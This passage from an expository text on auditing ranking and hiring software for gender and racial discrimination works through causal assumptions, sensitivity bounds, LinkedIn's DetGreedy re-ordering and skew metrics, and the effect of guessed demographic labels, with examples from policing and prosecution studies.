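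Repeating a test is also harder. An auditor who controls the inputs can submit the same pair of profiles again to see whether a difference was a fluke, or change one more detail to find its cause. When Behzad and colleagues repeated their LinkedIn searches over five days, some candidates dropped out of the top results. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people had found jobs or the software had reshuffled the list, because they could hold the query constant but not the candidates. A daily limit on how many people the account could view also restricted how often they could repeat the searches.

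### What description can still establish

Despite these problems, an auditor can still describe the result accurately. System A's shortlist is 40 percent women, drawn from a pool that is 50 percent women, however the software produced it. If the auditor has the whole list and knows everyone's gender, the figure for that search also has no sampling error. Behzad and colleagues' finding that women were under-represented in the first 25 results is this kind of description, though missing profiles and guessed genders make it somewhat uncertain.

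Descriptive results are also enough to check a company's claims about representation. In 2019, LinkedIn reported that after its re-ordering step, the worse-represented gender had, on average, about 99 percent of its proportional share of the first 100 results. Behzad and colleagues did not need to know how LinkedIn had scored anyone to show that their searches fell short of this figure. However, they could not tell from the shortfall alone whether it was caused by the scoring, a change in the re-ordering step or something else.

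Equal representation on a shortlist doesn't prove that the selection was fair. System C's shortlist has 25 men and 25 women, but 40 of the 200 profiles would make the list as men and miss it as women. A woman who missed the list because of her gender has good reason to reject that result, even though someone who cares only about the final balance may accept it.

For a disparate-impact claim, the raw gap may be more useful than the direct effect. Women lose as many places under System A as under System B, but a matched test would miss the loss under A. An auditor who obtained the reply rates and adjusted for them would also find no gap in System A. This would correctly indicate that the software does not use gender, but the adjustment would remove from the comparison the practice that disadvantages women.

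Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias and illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in US law. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Comparing Black and white employees with the same education would have hidden the requirement's effect.

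The choice of adjustments can greatly change the size of a measured disparity. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and compared how often officers searched people of different races for weapons. The racial disparities were much larger when the researchers adjusted only for the estimated risk that a person was armed than when they adjusted for every recorded detail.

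As in the earlier search pool, a disparate-impact claim against System A would depend on whether reply rates are related to the job. An outside auditor could add little to that argument because the shortlist doesn't show whether the software used reply rates.

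## Which assumptions must replace random assignment?

An auditor who can't assign names at random can still estimate the direct effect of a group signal by comparing real candidates. The estimate relies on assuming that men and women with the same recorded features don't differ in unrecorded ones, that the pool contains comparable people from both groups, and that the statistical model has the right form. The auditor must also choose which features to adjust for, and the right choice depends on whether the question is about disparate treatment or disparate impact.

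### Subset ignorability

Gaebler and colleagues state the central assumption for a two-stage process, such as an arrest followed by a prosecutor's decision to press charges. In a search tool, retrieval corresponds to the arrest and scoring to the charging decision. Search results omit members whom the software never retrieved, just as a prosecutor's files omit people whom the police let go.

Let M = 1 for every candidate the software retrieves. Let Z be the group signal that reaches the scoring stage, X the recorded features, and Y(z) the outcome a candidate would get under signal z. Subset ignorability is the condition

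Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for each value of z

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". Take all the retrieved candidates with the same recorded features. If the scoring software read every one of them as a man, the real men and the real women would make the shortlist at the same rate. The same would be true if it read every one of them as a woman.

Under this condition, the adjusted gap equals the direct effect of the signal on scoring:

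1. Among retrieved candidates with features x, the women's shortlisting rate under a woman's signal is the rate that the whole set would have under a woman's signal.
2. The software already reads the real women as women, so the auditor can observe this rate.
3. By the same reasoning, the real men's rate is the rate that the whole set would have under a man's signal.
4. The difference between the two rates is the direct effect for people with features x. Averaging it over the pool gives the overall direct effect.

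The condition fails if the scoring software uses a hidden feature that differs between men and women with the same recorded features, as reply rates do in System A. No amount of ranking data can confirm that the condition holds, because the auditor never sees how a real woman would have scored as a man.

### A pool that is already biased

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, raise a serious objection to comparisons of this kind. Police records cover only the people officers stopped. Suppose officers stop white people only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop Black people whatever they are doing. The white people in the records will be more dangerous on average, so officers may use force against them more often. An analyst comparing the two groups will then find bias against white people. Adjusting for the recorded details may not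 help, because officers also respond to things the records leave out, such as a sense of threat.

The same thing can happen in a search. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and half of each group have profiles that closely match the query. The software retrieves everyone with a close match. It also retrieves all 50 of the other men but only 10 of the other 50 women. The scoring stage ignores gender and shortlists 80 percent of the close matches and 20 percent of the rest.

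| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Close matches shortlisted | 40 of 50 retrieved | 40 of 50 retrieved |
| Others shortlisted | 10 of 50 retrieved | 2 of 10 retrieved |
| Share of retrieved candidates | 50 of 100 (50 percent) | 42 of 60 (70 percent) |
| Share of qualified candidates | 50 of 100 (50 percent) | 42 of 100 (42 percent) |

The tool scores both groups alike, but women lose eight places because its retrieval is biased. An auditor who sees only the retrieved candidates and the shortlist will conclude that the tool favors women by 20 points.

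Gaebler and colleagues reply that, for a question about scoring, the treatment begins only when the scoring stage reads the gender signal. Retrieval comes earlier, so they count it as background, like a candidate's education. On this view, the auditor in the example made the ordinary mistake of omitting a relevant feature. The software shortlists 80 percent of each group among close matches and 20 percent of each group among the others, so an auditor who adjusts for the match correctly estimates an effect of zero.

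Knox and colleagues answered in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that subset ignorability holds only on a "knife edge". If the first stage is biased, the people who pass it will differ between groups in ways that affect the second decision, unless the differences happen to balance. If there are also hidden features, the bias from selection has to cancel the bias from those features exactly. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys took a middle position, confirming in *collider independence* that a counterexample from Gaebler's team works and arguing in *bias both ways* that the condition is more like a border than an edge, with bias running in opposite directions on either side. Biased selection can therefore make an audit overstate or understate discrimination.

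Both sides are right about different cases. The balance would be a coincidence if something unseen influenced both stages. Such an influence is likely when one police officer decides whom to stop and then whether to use force, and Gaebler and colleagues accept that such cases are hard. But the balance doesn't require a coincidence if the second decision depends only on recorded features, because people with the same features would then get the same treatment however they entered the pool. An auditor of a search tool faces the problem that Knox and colleagues describe if both stages use an input the auditor cannot see, such as a numerical summary of profile text that the software uses to retrieve people and then to score them.

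The timing argument also has a price, since it limits the result to discrimination in scoring. The effect of gender across both stages is

Total effect = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(a, M(a))]

where a and b are the men's and women's signals, M(a) and M(b) show whether the software would retrieve the candidate under each, and a candidate it doesn't retrieve has an outcome of zero. In the example, the total effect is −8 points and the direct effect on scoring is zero. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) shows that effects among recorded cases can't stand in for such wider effects. A clean result for scoring is therefore no evidence that the search as a whole is fair.

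An audit that started at retrieval would still leave out who joined the site, who had the experience to put in a profile, and any discrimination behind those facts. Gaebler and colleagues argue that no starting point is the natural one, so an auditor should say which decisions the estimate covers.

### What complete logs would provide

Subset ignorability is easier to justify for software than for human decision-makers. A prosecutor may react to a detail that no file records, but a scoring program can use only the inputs it receives and any random numbers it generates. If a log contains all of those inputs, two candidates with the same logged values would get the same score under the same gender signal, apart from chance. Subset ignorability then holds by construction.

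Gaebler and colleagues' simulation of a prosecutor who sees only a short file is a good model of this situation. Across versions of the simulation, being Black raised the chance of arrest by 20 to 40 percentage points. Officers were also more likely to report a drug deal when the suspect was Black, even if the behavior was the same. Yet the estimates of discrimination in charging were accurate whenever the analysis included everything in the file, so the analyst did not need to know why the police had arrested anyone.

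Besides the results page, a complete log would have to contain the values the software used when it scored the candidates, including its own predictions, such as the chance that a candidate will reply. It would also have to include the searcher's history if the software adapts to the person searching, and the rest of the candidate pool if each score depends on the other candidates. Roth and colleagues pointed out that companies often don't keep this information.

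### Overlap

Even a perfect log is not enough if it contains no comparable men and women. The overlap condition is

Pr(Z = z | X = x, M = 1) > 0, for both values of z and every x in the pool

The overlap assumption requires every combination of features in the pool to have some chance of belonging to a man and some chance of belonging to a woman. It fails, for example, if everyone in the pool who attended a particular college is a woman. The auditor then has no man whose outcome could show how the software would treat those women if it classified them as men.

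Complete logs make overlap harder to achieve. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion possible combinations, so even the 26,000 candidates in Behzad and colleagues' audit would contain very few exact matches. Researchers can fill some of the gaps with a statistical model if they assume that similar people get similar treatment. But the model can't help much if the other inputs together nearly determine gender, as first names, photographs, pronouns and membership of women's organizations can. If 998 of 1,000 candidates with similar profiles are women, overlap technically holds, but the estimated shortlisting rate for men is based on two people and can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

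The auditor can restore overlap by leaving the features that reveal gender out of the adjustment, but ignorability then fails if the software uses them. A better first step is to decide which inputs make up the group signal. An auditor might treat the name, photograph and gender field as the signal and hold all other features fixed. This makes the question clearer, though a profile full of women's organizations would still have few male counterparts.

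Unlike ignorability, overlap is an assumption the auditor can check, usually by predicting each candidate's group from the other features. Candidates with predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1 lack good comparisons. The auditor can exclude them, but the result then applies only to the candidates who remain. If the software treats women with unusually "female" profiles worst, this restriction excludes the women it harms most.

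### The shape of the model

Exact matches are rare, so auditors usually adjust for features with a regression, which predicts the outcome from group and features together. This requires a further assumption about how the features affect the outcome. If that assumption is wrong, the regression can create a gap between groups even if the auditor has recorded every relevant feature.

Suppose software ignores gender and shortlists half of the candidates with 15 years' experience and nobody else.

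| Experience | Men | Women | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40 | 10 | 0 percent |
| 10 years | 20 | 80 | 0 percent |
| 15 years | 40 | 10 | 50 percent |

Men and women both average 10 years of experience, but the software shortlists 20 men and 5 women. Because the averages are equal, a regression that assumes each extra year adds the same amount to the chance of being shortlisted will make no adjustment for experience and will estimate a gap of 15 points against women. Comparing men and women with the same number of years gives the correct gap of zero.

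Ranking software often has sharp cutoffs like this one and can use features in combination. Flexible models reduce the danger but need more data, especially where few men and women have similar profiles. Comparing several models helps because a gap that appears only under a straight-line model may come from the model.

### Which features to adjust for

To estimate a direct effect, an auditor should adjust for everything the software uses, whether or not it relates to the job, except the group signal itself and anything that happens after the software reads that signal. For example, recruiters open more profiles near the top of a list, so the number of times they opened each profile in that search is partly a result of the ranking. Adjusting for that count would remove some of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

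An auditor testing for disparate impact should not adjust for an unjustified feature, because using that feature may be the practice under challenge, like the diploma rule in *Griggs*. Jung and colleagues also cite redlining, in which American lenders denied mortgages to people from minority neighborhoods. Comparing applicants from the same neighborhood would hide that discrimination, and comparing candidates with the same zip code could do the same in an audit of hiring software.

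Auditors often can't tell whether a feature is a proxy for a protected trait or a job qualification. A zip code may stand in for race, but it may also indicate whether someone can get to work on time. If the audit doesn't control for zip code, a legitimate rule could look discriminatory, but controlling for it could hide an illegitimate rule.

Jung and colleagues propose adjusting for a single estimate of merit. In hiring, the analyst would use all the available information to predict how well each candidate would do the job, then compare the treatment of men and women with the same prediction. Zip code would affect the comparison only to the extent that it predicted performance, and a diploma requirement unrelated to the work would no longer hide a gap between men and women.

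The method suits decisions with a clear, measurable goal, such as finding weapons in a police search. It is harder to apply to hiring because employers see job performance only for the people they hire, and managers' ratings may be biased. An outside auditor of a search tool usually has no performance data.

### CONDOR, a test for opaque rankings

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents a test for auditors who have a ranking and the candidates' features but can't see how the software scores anyone. The test, called CONDOR, examines the hypothesis

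Z ⊥ R | X

where Z is now the protected traits, R is the ranking and X is the job-related features. The hypothesis says that group has no remaining relationship with rank among people with the same features. Unlike subset ignorability, it concerns only observed quantities, so data can count against it.

With a single feature, the idea is simple. Predict each candidate's rank from experience and keep the errors. Then predict each candidate's gender from experience and keep those errors too. If the two sets of errors are related, gender tells us something about rank that experience doesn't. CONDOR applies this idea to many features and to curved relationships:

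1. It builds three tables that record how similar each candidate is to every other, in job-related features (K_X), protected traits (K_Z) and rank (K_R).
2. It removes the part of the other two tables that the job-related features explain. To do this, it calculates A = I − K_X(K_X + nεI)⁻¹, where n is the number of candidates, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant, and replaces K_Z with A K_Z A and K_R with A K_R A. This step is called residualization.
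3. It converts the remaining similarities into distances between candidates and centers them, so that only relative distances matter.
4. It measures how closely the distances in protected traits track the distances in rank. The result is a score from 0 to 1, which in theory is 0 if the hypothesis is true.
5. It fits a model that predicts protected traits from job-related features, uses the model to generate 1,000 artificial sets of traits, and recalculates the score for each. The artificial traits have a realistic relationship with the features but no further connection to the ranking. The p-value is the share of artificial scores at least as high as the real one.

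If 20 of the 1,000 artificial scores reach the real score, the p-value is 0.02 and the test rejects the hypothesis at the usual 5 percent level. The p-value is exact only if the model in the last step is correct. Auditors can't compare scores from different datasets, because the scores depend on the size and spread of the data.

Ferrara first tested CONDOR on artificial rankings of 1,000 people with a known amount of direct influence from protected traits. CONDOR detected no direct influence when there was none and generally detected it when it was present, although some results were close to the 5 percent threshold. Partial distance correlation, an older method, falsely detected direct influence in nearly every setting that had none.

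The next experiments combined rankings generated by the researchers with real people's features, taken from US census records and a dataset of criminal defendants. When the researchers replaced the protected trait with random noise, CONDOR correctly found no relationship, while two of the three rival methods reported one. But in the defendant data, every method passed rankings into which the researchers had built a small direct influence from the protected traits. Although Ferrara counts these results as correct, they show that a pass can mean the influence was too weak to detect.

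A pass can also result from a lack of overlap. If the job-related features reveal everyone's gender, nothing about gender remains after the second step, so the test can't detect even heavy reliance on gender. Ferrara notes that a test should find no remaining relationship in this case. The thesis is inconsistent about which end of its scale represents a lack of overlap, so the published results don't show clearly how CONDOR handles it.

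To interpret a rejection, Ferrara adds a second test of whether group and rank are related before adjusting for features. Ferrara calls the influence indirect if they are related overall but not among people with the same features, and direct if they are related in both tests. Ferrara describes a relationship that appears only after adjustment as causally impossible, but it can occur when two effects cancel. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are experienced, and the software shortlists 60 percent of the experienced men, 40 percent of the experienced women and nobody else. It shortlists 24 people from each group, so there is no overall gap, but it disadvantages experienced women.

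Using the word "direct" also requires assuming that the ranking software had no information except the recorded features and the protected traits. Otherwise, a hidden feature such as reply rate could produce the same rejection. Systems A and B from the previous section give identical shortlists from the same recorded skills, so CONDOR must return the same result for both, although only B uses gender. It would also pass System C, which discriminates most severely of the three.

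Ferrara's last experiment treats outcomes in five public datasets as rankings by an unknown system, and reports a direct influence of race in the census data, where the outcome is income. Many things that affect income are missing from those records, and no single decision-maker set everyone's pay. So although the result is good evidence of a racial gap that the recorded features don't explain, it is poor evidence that someone used race, a conclusion that an auditor with complete logs could draw.

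### A demonstration with felony arrests

Gaebler and colleagues applied the main assumptions to real charging decisions in a large US county. In their summary, they report about 20,000 felony arrests from 2013 to 2019, but their analyses use 34,871 cases for gender and 25,918 for race. The recorded features include the alleged offenses, criminal history, the place and time, and whether a weapon was involved.

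The researchers first checked overlap by predicting each person's gender and race from the other features. Few of the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they kept all the cases. They then estimated the adjusted gaps with a linear regression.

| | Charging rates | Adjusted gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 51 and 45 percent | 2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |
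| Black compared with white suspects | 51 and 50 percent | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |

If ignorability holds and the model is right, prosecutors charged men slightly more often because of their gender and showed no clear racial bias. But ignorability can't hold exactly, because prosecutors also used information missing from the data, such as forensic evidence.

The results also don't measure disparities in who was arrested. Prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at nearly identical rates in 1,637 drug-possession cases, but 62 percent of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population.

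### How strong would a hidden feature have to be?

Since hidden features are almost certain to exist, the useful question is how strong one would need to be to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett describe the strength of a hidden feature with two numbers. R²_Z is the share of the variation in group that it explains, out of what the recorded features leave unexplained. R²_Y is the same share for the outcome, after taking account of group as well. The size of the bias is then

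|bias| = SE × √(df × R²_Y × R²_Z / (1 − R²_Z))

where SE is the standard error of the adjusted gap and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of people minus the number of features in the regression.

A simpler summary is the robustness value. This is the strength at which a hidden feature, equally related to group and outcome, would reduce the estimate to zero. An outsider can calculate it from published results, as here for the gender gap in charging:

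1. The 95 percent interval is 2.3 points wide, so the standard error is about 2.3 / 3.92 = 0.59 points.
2. The estimate divided by its standard error is 2.5 / 0.59, or about 4.3 after allowing for rounding.
3. Dividing by the square root of the degrees of freedom gives f = 4.3 / √34,871 ≈ 0.023.
4. The robustness value is ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percent.

The finding is much less secure than its narrow confidence interval makes it look. A hidden feature that explained just 2.3 percent of the remaining variation in both gender and charging could account for the whole gap. One that explained 1 percent of the remaining variation in gender and 5 percent in charging would account for almost all of it.

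The estimated racial gap is close to zero, but a hidden feature could be masking a larger gap. A feature with the same strengths of 1 and 5 percent could move the estimate by about 1.8 points in either direction, to −2.6 or 1.0.

To judge whether such features are plausible, Gaebler and colleagues compared them with recorded ones. A hidden feature as informative as criminal history would not reverse either estimate. One as informative as the alleged offenses could reverse the racial estimate and would come close to reversing the gender estimate. In the most extreme comparison, a feature as informative as everything on record except the alleged offenses could turn the racial gap into an effect of more than 13 points. The researchers still conclude that race and gender had limited effects. That conclusion is reasonable if forensic evidence adds only a little to what the file already contains,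 but the data don't show this.

Cinelli and Hazlett show that these informal comparisons can mislead because the hidden feature can distort the apparent importance of the recorded ones. They offer a formal bound instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when recorded and hidden features are correlated. This is a likely problem in hiring, where experienced people may answer recruiters more or less often than beginners do.

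### Reporting a range

An auditor can use the same calculation to compute bounds, a range of effects consistent with the data and a stated limit on hidden features. If no hidden feature explains more than 1 percent of the remaining variation in gender and 5 percent in charging, the gender effect lies between about 0 and 5 points, before allowing for sampling error. Readers who find the limit too generous or too strict can substitute their own, which they cannot do with a single figure of 2.5 points.

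Bounds can also cover the discrimination in retrieval that subset ignorability leaves out. Knox and colleagues show that also knowing each group's total before the first stage would be enough to calculate the overall effect, provided the groups are comparable at that point, at least after adjusting for recorded features. In the earlier search, those totals are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and they give the correct total effect of −8 points.

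Suppose the auditor knows that the search missed no qualified men and somewhere between 20 and 60 qualified women. The software shortlisted 42 women, so their overall rate is between 35 percent (42 of 120) and 52.5 percent (42 of 80). The men's rate is 50 percent. The total effect is therefore between −15 and 2.5 percentage points, and the auditor can't be sure that the search disadvantages women.

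With no totals for police encounters, Knox and colleagues narrowed the range with further assumptions. One is that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would ignore someone from a minority. The equivalent for a search tool would be that retrieval never favors a woman over a man with the same profile, which could easily be false in a search for nurses. The researchers also had to assume how severe the bias in stops was, which their article gives as 0.32 for Black civilians. They estimated that discrimination accounted for 39 percent of the force that New York police used against Black and Hispanic people, compared with 10 percent if stops were unbiased. The exact figures need caution because Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later published a *Corrigendum* to a table of their bounds.

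For some searches, outside statistics can supply the missing totals. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) gives the example of certified nurses in the United States, among whom women outnumber men by about 9.5 to 1. But no such figure exists for Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with at least three years' experience. For a search that narrow, the auditor would probably need the platform's count of the people its software passed over, and even that would omit qualified people who never joined the site.

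## How do competition for rank and guessed group labels affect an audit?

The formulas so far treat each candidate's outcome separately and take everyone's group as known. But in a ranked list, one candidate can move up only if another moves down. Outside auditors also usually have to guess candidates' gender and race, often from names.

### How one label moves several people

DetGreedy, LinkedIn's published re-ordering method, shows how candidates affect one another. It picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate unless a gender is about to fall below its minimum or has reached its maximum. If a gender makes up a share p of the pool, its minimum in the top k is p × k rounded down, and its maximum is p × k rounded up.

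Suppose a search returns ten candidates, A to J in order of score. D, F, H and J are women, so women's share is 40 percent. A and B take the first two places. At the third place, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds down to one, so the top three must include at least one woman and D moves ahead of C. At the fifth place the minimum rises to two, so F moves ahead of E.

If only D's label changes, from woman to man, women's share falls to 30 percent, so the list does not have to include a woman until fourth place, which goes to F.

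| Place | Order by score | DetGreedy | DetGreedy with D labeled a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (man) | A | A |
| 2 | B (man) | B | B |
| 3 | C (man) | D | C |
| 4 | D (woman) | C | F |
| 5 | E (man) | F | D |
| 6 | F (woman) | E | E |
| 7 | G (man) | G | H |
| 8 | H (woman) | H | G |
| 9 | I (man) | I | I |
| 10 | J (woman) | J | J |

D drops two places. C, F and H each rise one and G falls one, although nothing in their profiles has changed. This is interference, which means that one candidate's outcome depends on the features or group of others. In a pool of thousands, one label would barely alter women's share, but candidates would still change places, with women below D tending to move up and men below D tending to move down.

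Interference makes the direct effect ambiguous until the auditor specifies what happens to everyone else's label. If the other nine labels stay the same, a woman's label moves D up two places. If all ten labels changed at once, the average rank would stay the same, because the ranks 1 to 10 always average 5.5. An auditor who measured gender's effect on the average rank of the whole pool would therefore find no effect in any system, however biased.

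Competition for rank also affects audits that use matched inputs. If an auditor put a man's and a woman's version of one profile into the same search, the two would compete with each other, and both would count toward the gender shares. Running the search once with each version removes that competition, but the result still applies only to that pool of competing profiles.

### Effects on scores and effects on ranks

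Relabeling D changed a rank without changing any score. Scores can also change without changing any rank. In the original DetGreedy list, all four women got their places because the minimum required a woman at that point. If the scoring model took 50 points off every woman's score, the list would be the same. An auditor who saw only the list could not detect this severe penalty, which would be visible in the scores.

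Behzad and colleagues describe DetGreedy as never comparing men's scores with women's, but the algorithm that Geyik and colleagues published does compare them whenever neither gender has reached its maximum. Still, each gender's minimum and maximum numbers in the top k differ by at most one, so even a huge penalty on women's scores can reduce the number of women there by only one. When this kind of re-ordering works, a balanced list is very weak evidence that the underlying scores are fair.

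### Skew and its limits

The simplest measure of a ranking is the difference between a group's share of the top k and its share of the pool. LinkedIn uses a ratio instead:

Skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k / group's share of the pool)

A Skew@k of zero means a group's share of the top k results equals its share of the pool. If women are 40 percent of the pool and 31 of the first 100 results, Skew@100 is ln(0.31 / 0.40), or about −0.25. MinSkew@k is the lowest Skew@k of any group, so it measures the skew for whichever gender is worse represented in that search.

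In 2018, LinkedIn gave re-ordered results to a random half of its recruiters for three weeks. The average MinSkew@100 was −0.259 for recruiters who got ordinary results and −0.011 for those who got re-ordered ones. Since e^−0.259 is about 0.77, the worse-represented gender had roughly 77 percent of its expected share without re-ordering, compared with 99 percent with it. These percentages assume natural logarithms, which Geyik and colleagues use to define skew. But one of their examples gives −0.3 for a group with half its expected share, which is the base-10 value, while the natural logarithm is −0.69. If the test results were also in base 10, −0.259 would mean 55 percent.

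MinSkew can never be positive, because at least one group's share of the top k is always at or below its share of the pool. Random ordering will therefore produce negative values on average. For example, if a large pool is half women, whichever gender gets fewer of the first 25 places will average about 10.5 of them, or 84 percent of its proportional share of 12.5. An auditor should compare MinSkew with its value in shuffled lists, which Behzad and colleagues also calculated, as well as with zero.

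Exact parity is often impossible when k is small. If women are 10 percent of the pool, parity in the first 25 places would require 2.5 women. Two women give a skew of −0.22 and three give 0.18. Behzad and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the smallest possible skew, here 0.18, from the size of the observed skew and keeping the original sign, so a list with two women scores −0.04.

DetGreedy's rounding can also consistently disadvantage one group. If women make up 10 percent of the pool, the required minimum number of women stays at zero until the tenth place, so the first nine places can all go to men. In the ten-person example, the women come third, fifth, eighth and tenth, the latest places the rule permits. Their average rank is 6.5, compared with 4.8 for the men.

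### Why the top matters more

Recruiters usually start at the top of a list and may never reach the later pages, so a place near the top is worth more. Some measures therefore weight each place by the attention it is likely to get. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) assumes that each place gets 98.5 percent as much attention as the one above it. The first 25 results then get 31 percent of all attention, and results 76 to 100 get 10 percent.

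*Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives another common weight, 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which falls much faster over the first few places. In the ten-person list, the average woman gets 98 percent as much attention as the average man with the gentler weights, but 73 percent with the steeper ones. The list meets DetGreedy's limits at every depth in both cases, so meeting them does not guarantee equal attention. To measure the remaining gap, an auditor would need to know how far down recruiters read.

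### Which pool is the right comparison?

If 8 of the first 25 results are women, their share is 32 percent. That is 80 percent of their expected share if the baseline is a retrieved list that is 40 percent women, and 107 percent if the baseline is an occupation that is 30 percent women. Both calculations are correct, but only the first suggests a bias against women.

LinkedIn bases its target gender mix on the people who match the recruiter's search. Geyik and colleagues relate this to equal opportunity, a standard under which qualified men and women have the same chance of reaching the top results. The link holds only if everyone who matches the search counts as qualified. Any bias in which people the search retrieves also carries over into the target.

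Outside statistics avoid that problem but may describe the wrong people. Behzad and colleagues recorded only the first 200 results of their general searches, so they tried two comparisons. One used those 200 people as the pool, and the other used national figures for each occupation, although the searches covered only the New York area. White candidates were under-represented in nearly every search when compared with the national figures, but when the first 200 results were the pool, neither white candidates nor everyone else combined were consistently disadvantaged.

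Using the full list as the pool also means that any gap between the top results and the pool must shrink to zero by the last place, where the two are identical. One of Behzad and colleagues' searches returned 111 people, so the first 100 are 90 percent of the pool and can't differ from it by much. A gap that fades further down the list is therefore weak evidence that the software is correcting for gender, unless it fades faster than it would by arithmetic alone.

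### Guessing gender and race from names

Behzad and colleagues guessed gender by looking up each first name in US Social Security records and choosing the gender more common for that name. They sent names missing from the records to two commercial services, which left 2.3 percent of candidates unlabeled. Two of the researchers then labeled 5,700 people by hand, using full names and any profile pictures, and their labels matched the automatic ones 95 percent of the time.

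Race was much harder to infer. A program that uses first and last names sorted candidates into four groups, but its labels matched the researchers' in only 65.5 percent of 400 cases. Reducing the groups to white and everyone else raised the match to 72 percent. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 88 percent of these simpler labels. Their labels are also guesses, so agreement with them is a rough guide to accuracy.

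Auditors who know where people live can estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines surname with the racial makeup of an area. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and the rest are white, and the share of Black Americans who live in a certain area is three times the share of white Americans who do. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67 percent. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which can fail when relatives live near one another.

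### Why wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a pool has equal numbers of men and women, and the auditor mislabels a share e of each group. Assume these errors are unrelated to how the software treats people. Let W and M be the true shortlisting rates for women and men.

1. Of the people labeled women, a share 1 − e are women and a share e are men. Their shortlisting rate is (1 − e)W + eM.
2. By the same reasoning, the rate for people labeled men is (1 − e)M + eW.
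3. Subtracting gives (1 − 2e)(W − M).

Labels that are 95 percent accurate therefore preserve 90 percent of the gap, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9. Labels that are 72 percent accurate preserve only 44 percent, so the same gap would appear as 4.4 points. If the guesses were no better than a coin toss, the measured gap would be zero.

An auditor who knows the error rate of the guessed labels, e, can correct the measured gap by dividing it by 1 − 2e, but this also magnifies the chance error. At 72 percent label accuracy, the auditor needs about five times as many candidates to be as precise as someone with correct labels.

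Labeling errors shrink the measured gap more when the group is small. In a pool of 1,000 people of whom 100 belong to a minority, a 5 percent error rate mislabels 5 of the minority members and 45 of the other 900 people. The auditor then counts 140 people as minority members, but 45 of them, almost a third, are not. A gap measured with these labels is only 67 percent of its true size.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that, for any number of groups, the figure for each guessed group is a weighted average of the true figures for everyone placed in it. This mixing narrows the overall spread between groups if mistakes in opposite directions balance, for example if as many white people are labeled Black as Black people are labeled white.

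### When the errors are related to the outcome

The shrinkage formula fails if mislabeled people fare differently from others in their group. Xin and colleagues tested this with 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and gender in the same zip code. If wrong guesses had only mixed the groups, the measured gap between Black and white voters would have been 36 percent smaller than the true gap. But when they used guessed race with these premiums, the measured gap was 29 percent larger than the true one.

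The likely reason is that both the guessed label and the premium depended on address. White people in areas with many Black residents were more likely to be mislabeled and also tended to face higher premiums. The gap estimated from guessed labels was still too large after the researchers adjusted for local income, poverty and unemployment.

The equivalent problem in a ranking is an error rate that changes with rank. Suppose a pool has 100 men and 100 women, and the first 50 results contain 25 of each. The auditor mislabels five of the women in the top 50 as men and makes no other mistakes. The auditor then counts 20 women in the top 50, or 40 percent, and 95 in the pool, or 47.5 percent. Women appear to have 84 percent of their expected share of the top 50, even though the list is balanced and 97.5 percent of the labels are correct. This could happen if the top results included more people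 from abroad, whose names US birth records cover poorly.

Labeling errors can also hide a real gap. Ghazimatin and colleagues give the example of a list that ranks Bob first, followed by Charles, Alicia and Clair. If a program labels Charles a woman and Clair a man, the genders look evenly spread (man, woman, woman, man), although both men rank above both women.

They also prove that guessed labels alone can't reveal whether a ranking is fair. If a list puts everyone labeled a man above everyone labeled a woman, the labels may be right and the ranking as unfair as possible. Or the ranking may ignore gender, while the labeling program calls everyone in the top half a man and everyone in the bottom half a woman. The auditor sees the same list in both cases. No real program is that bad, but without an outside check on its errors, the auditor can't tell how much they depend on rank.

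### Probabilities instead of labels

Many auditors avoid assigning each candidate a single label. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) proposes a weighted estimate, in which a candidate with a 70 percent chance of being a woman counts as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man. This uses more of the information in the name, but it can fail when there is discrimination.

Suppose ten candidates are called Taylor, five women and five men, and the software shortlists only the men. The weighted method counts each shortlisted Taylor as half a woman and half a man, so it finds no gap among the Taylors. More generally, *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) states that the weighted estimate is biased whenever outcomes differ by group among people with the same other features.

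### What corrections can do

Corrections need outside information about the errors. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, developed one for audits of online advertising. The auditor shows two ads to the same audience at the same time and compares who sees them. The auditor chooses the audience using guessed race, and the platform reports only totals, so nobody can correct the labels person by person. Their method has three steps:

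1. Estimate how often the labels are wrong from voter records that include reported race.
2. Find the delivery rate and the degree of bias that would produce the platform's totals, given those errors.
3. Use these to estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad, and test the difference.

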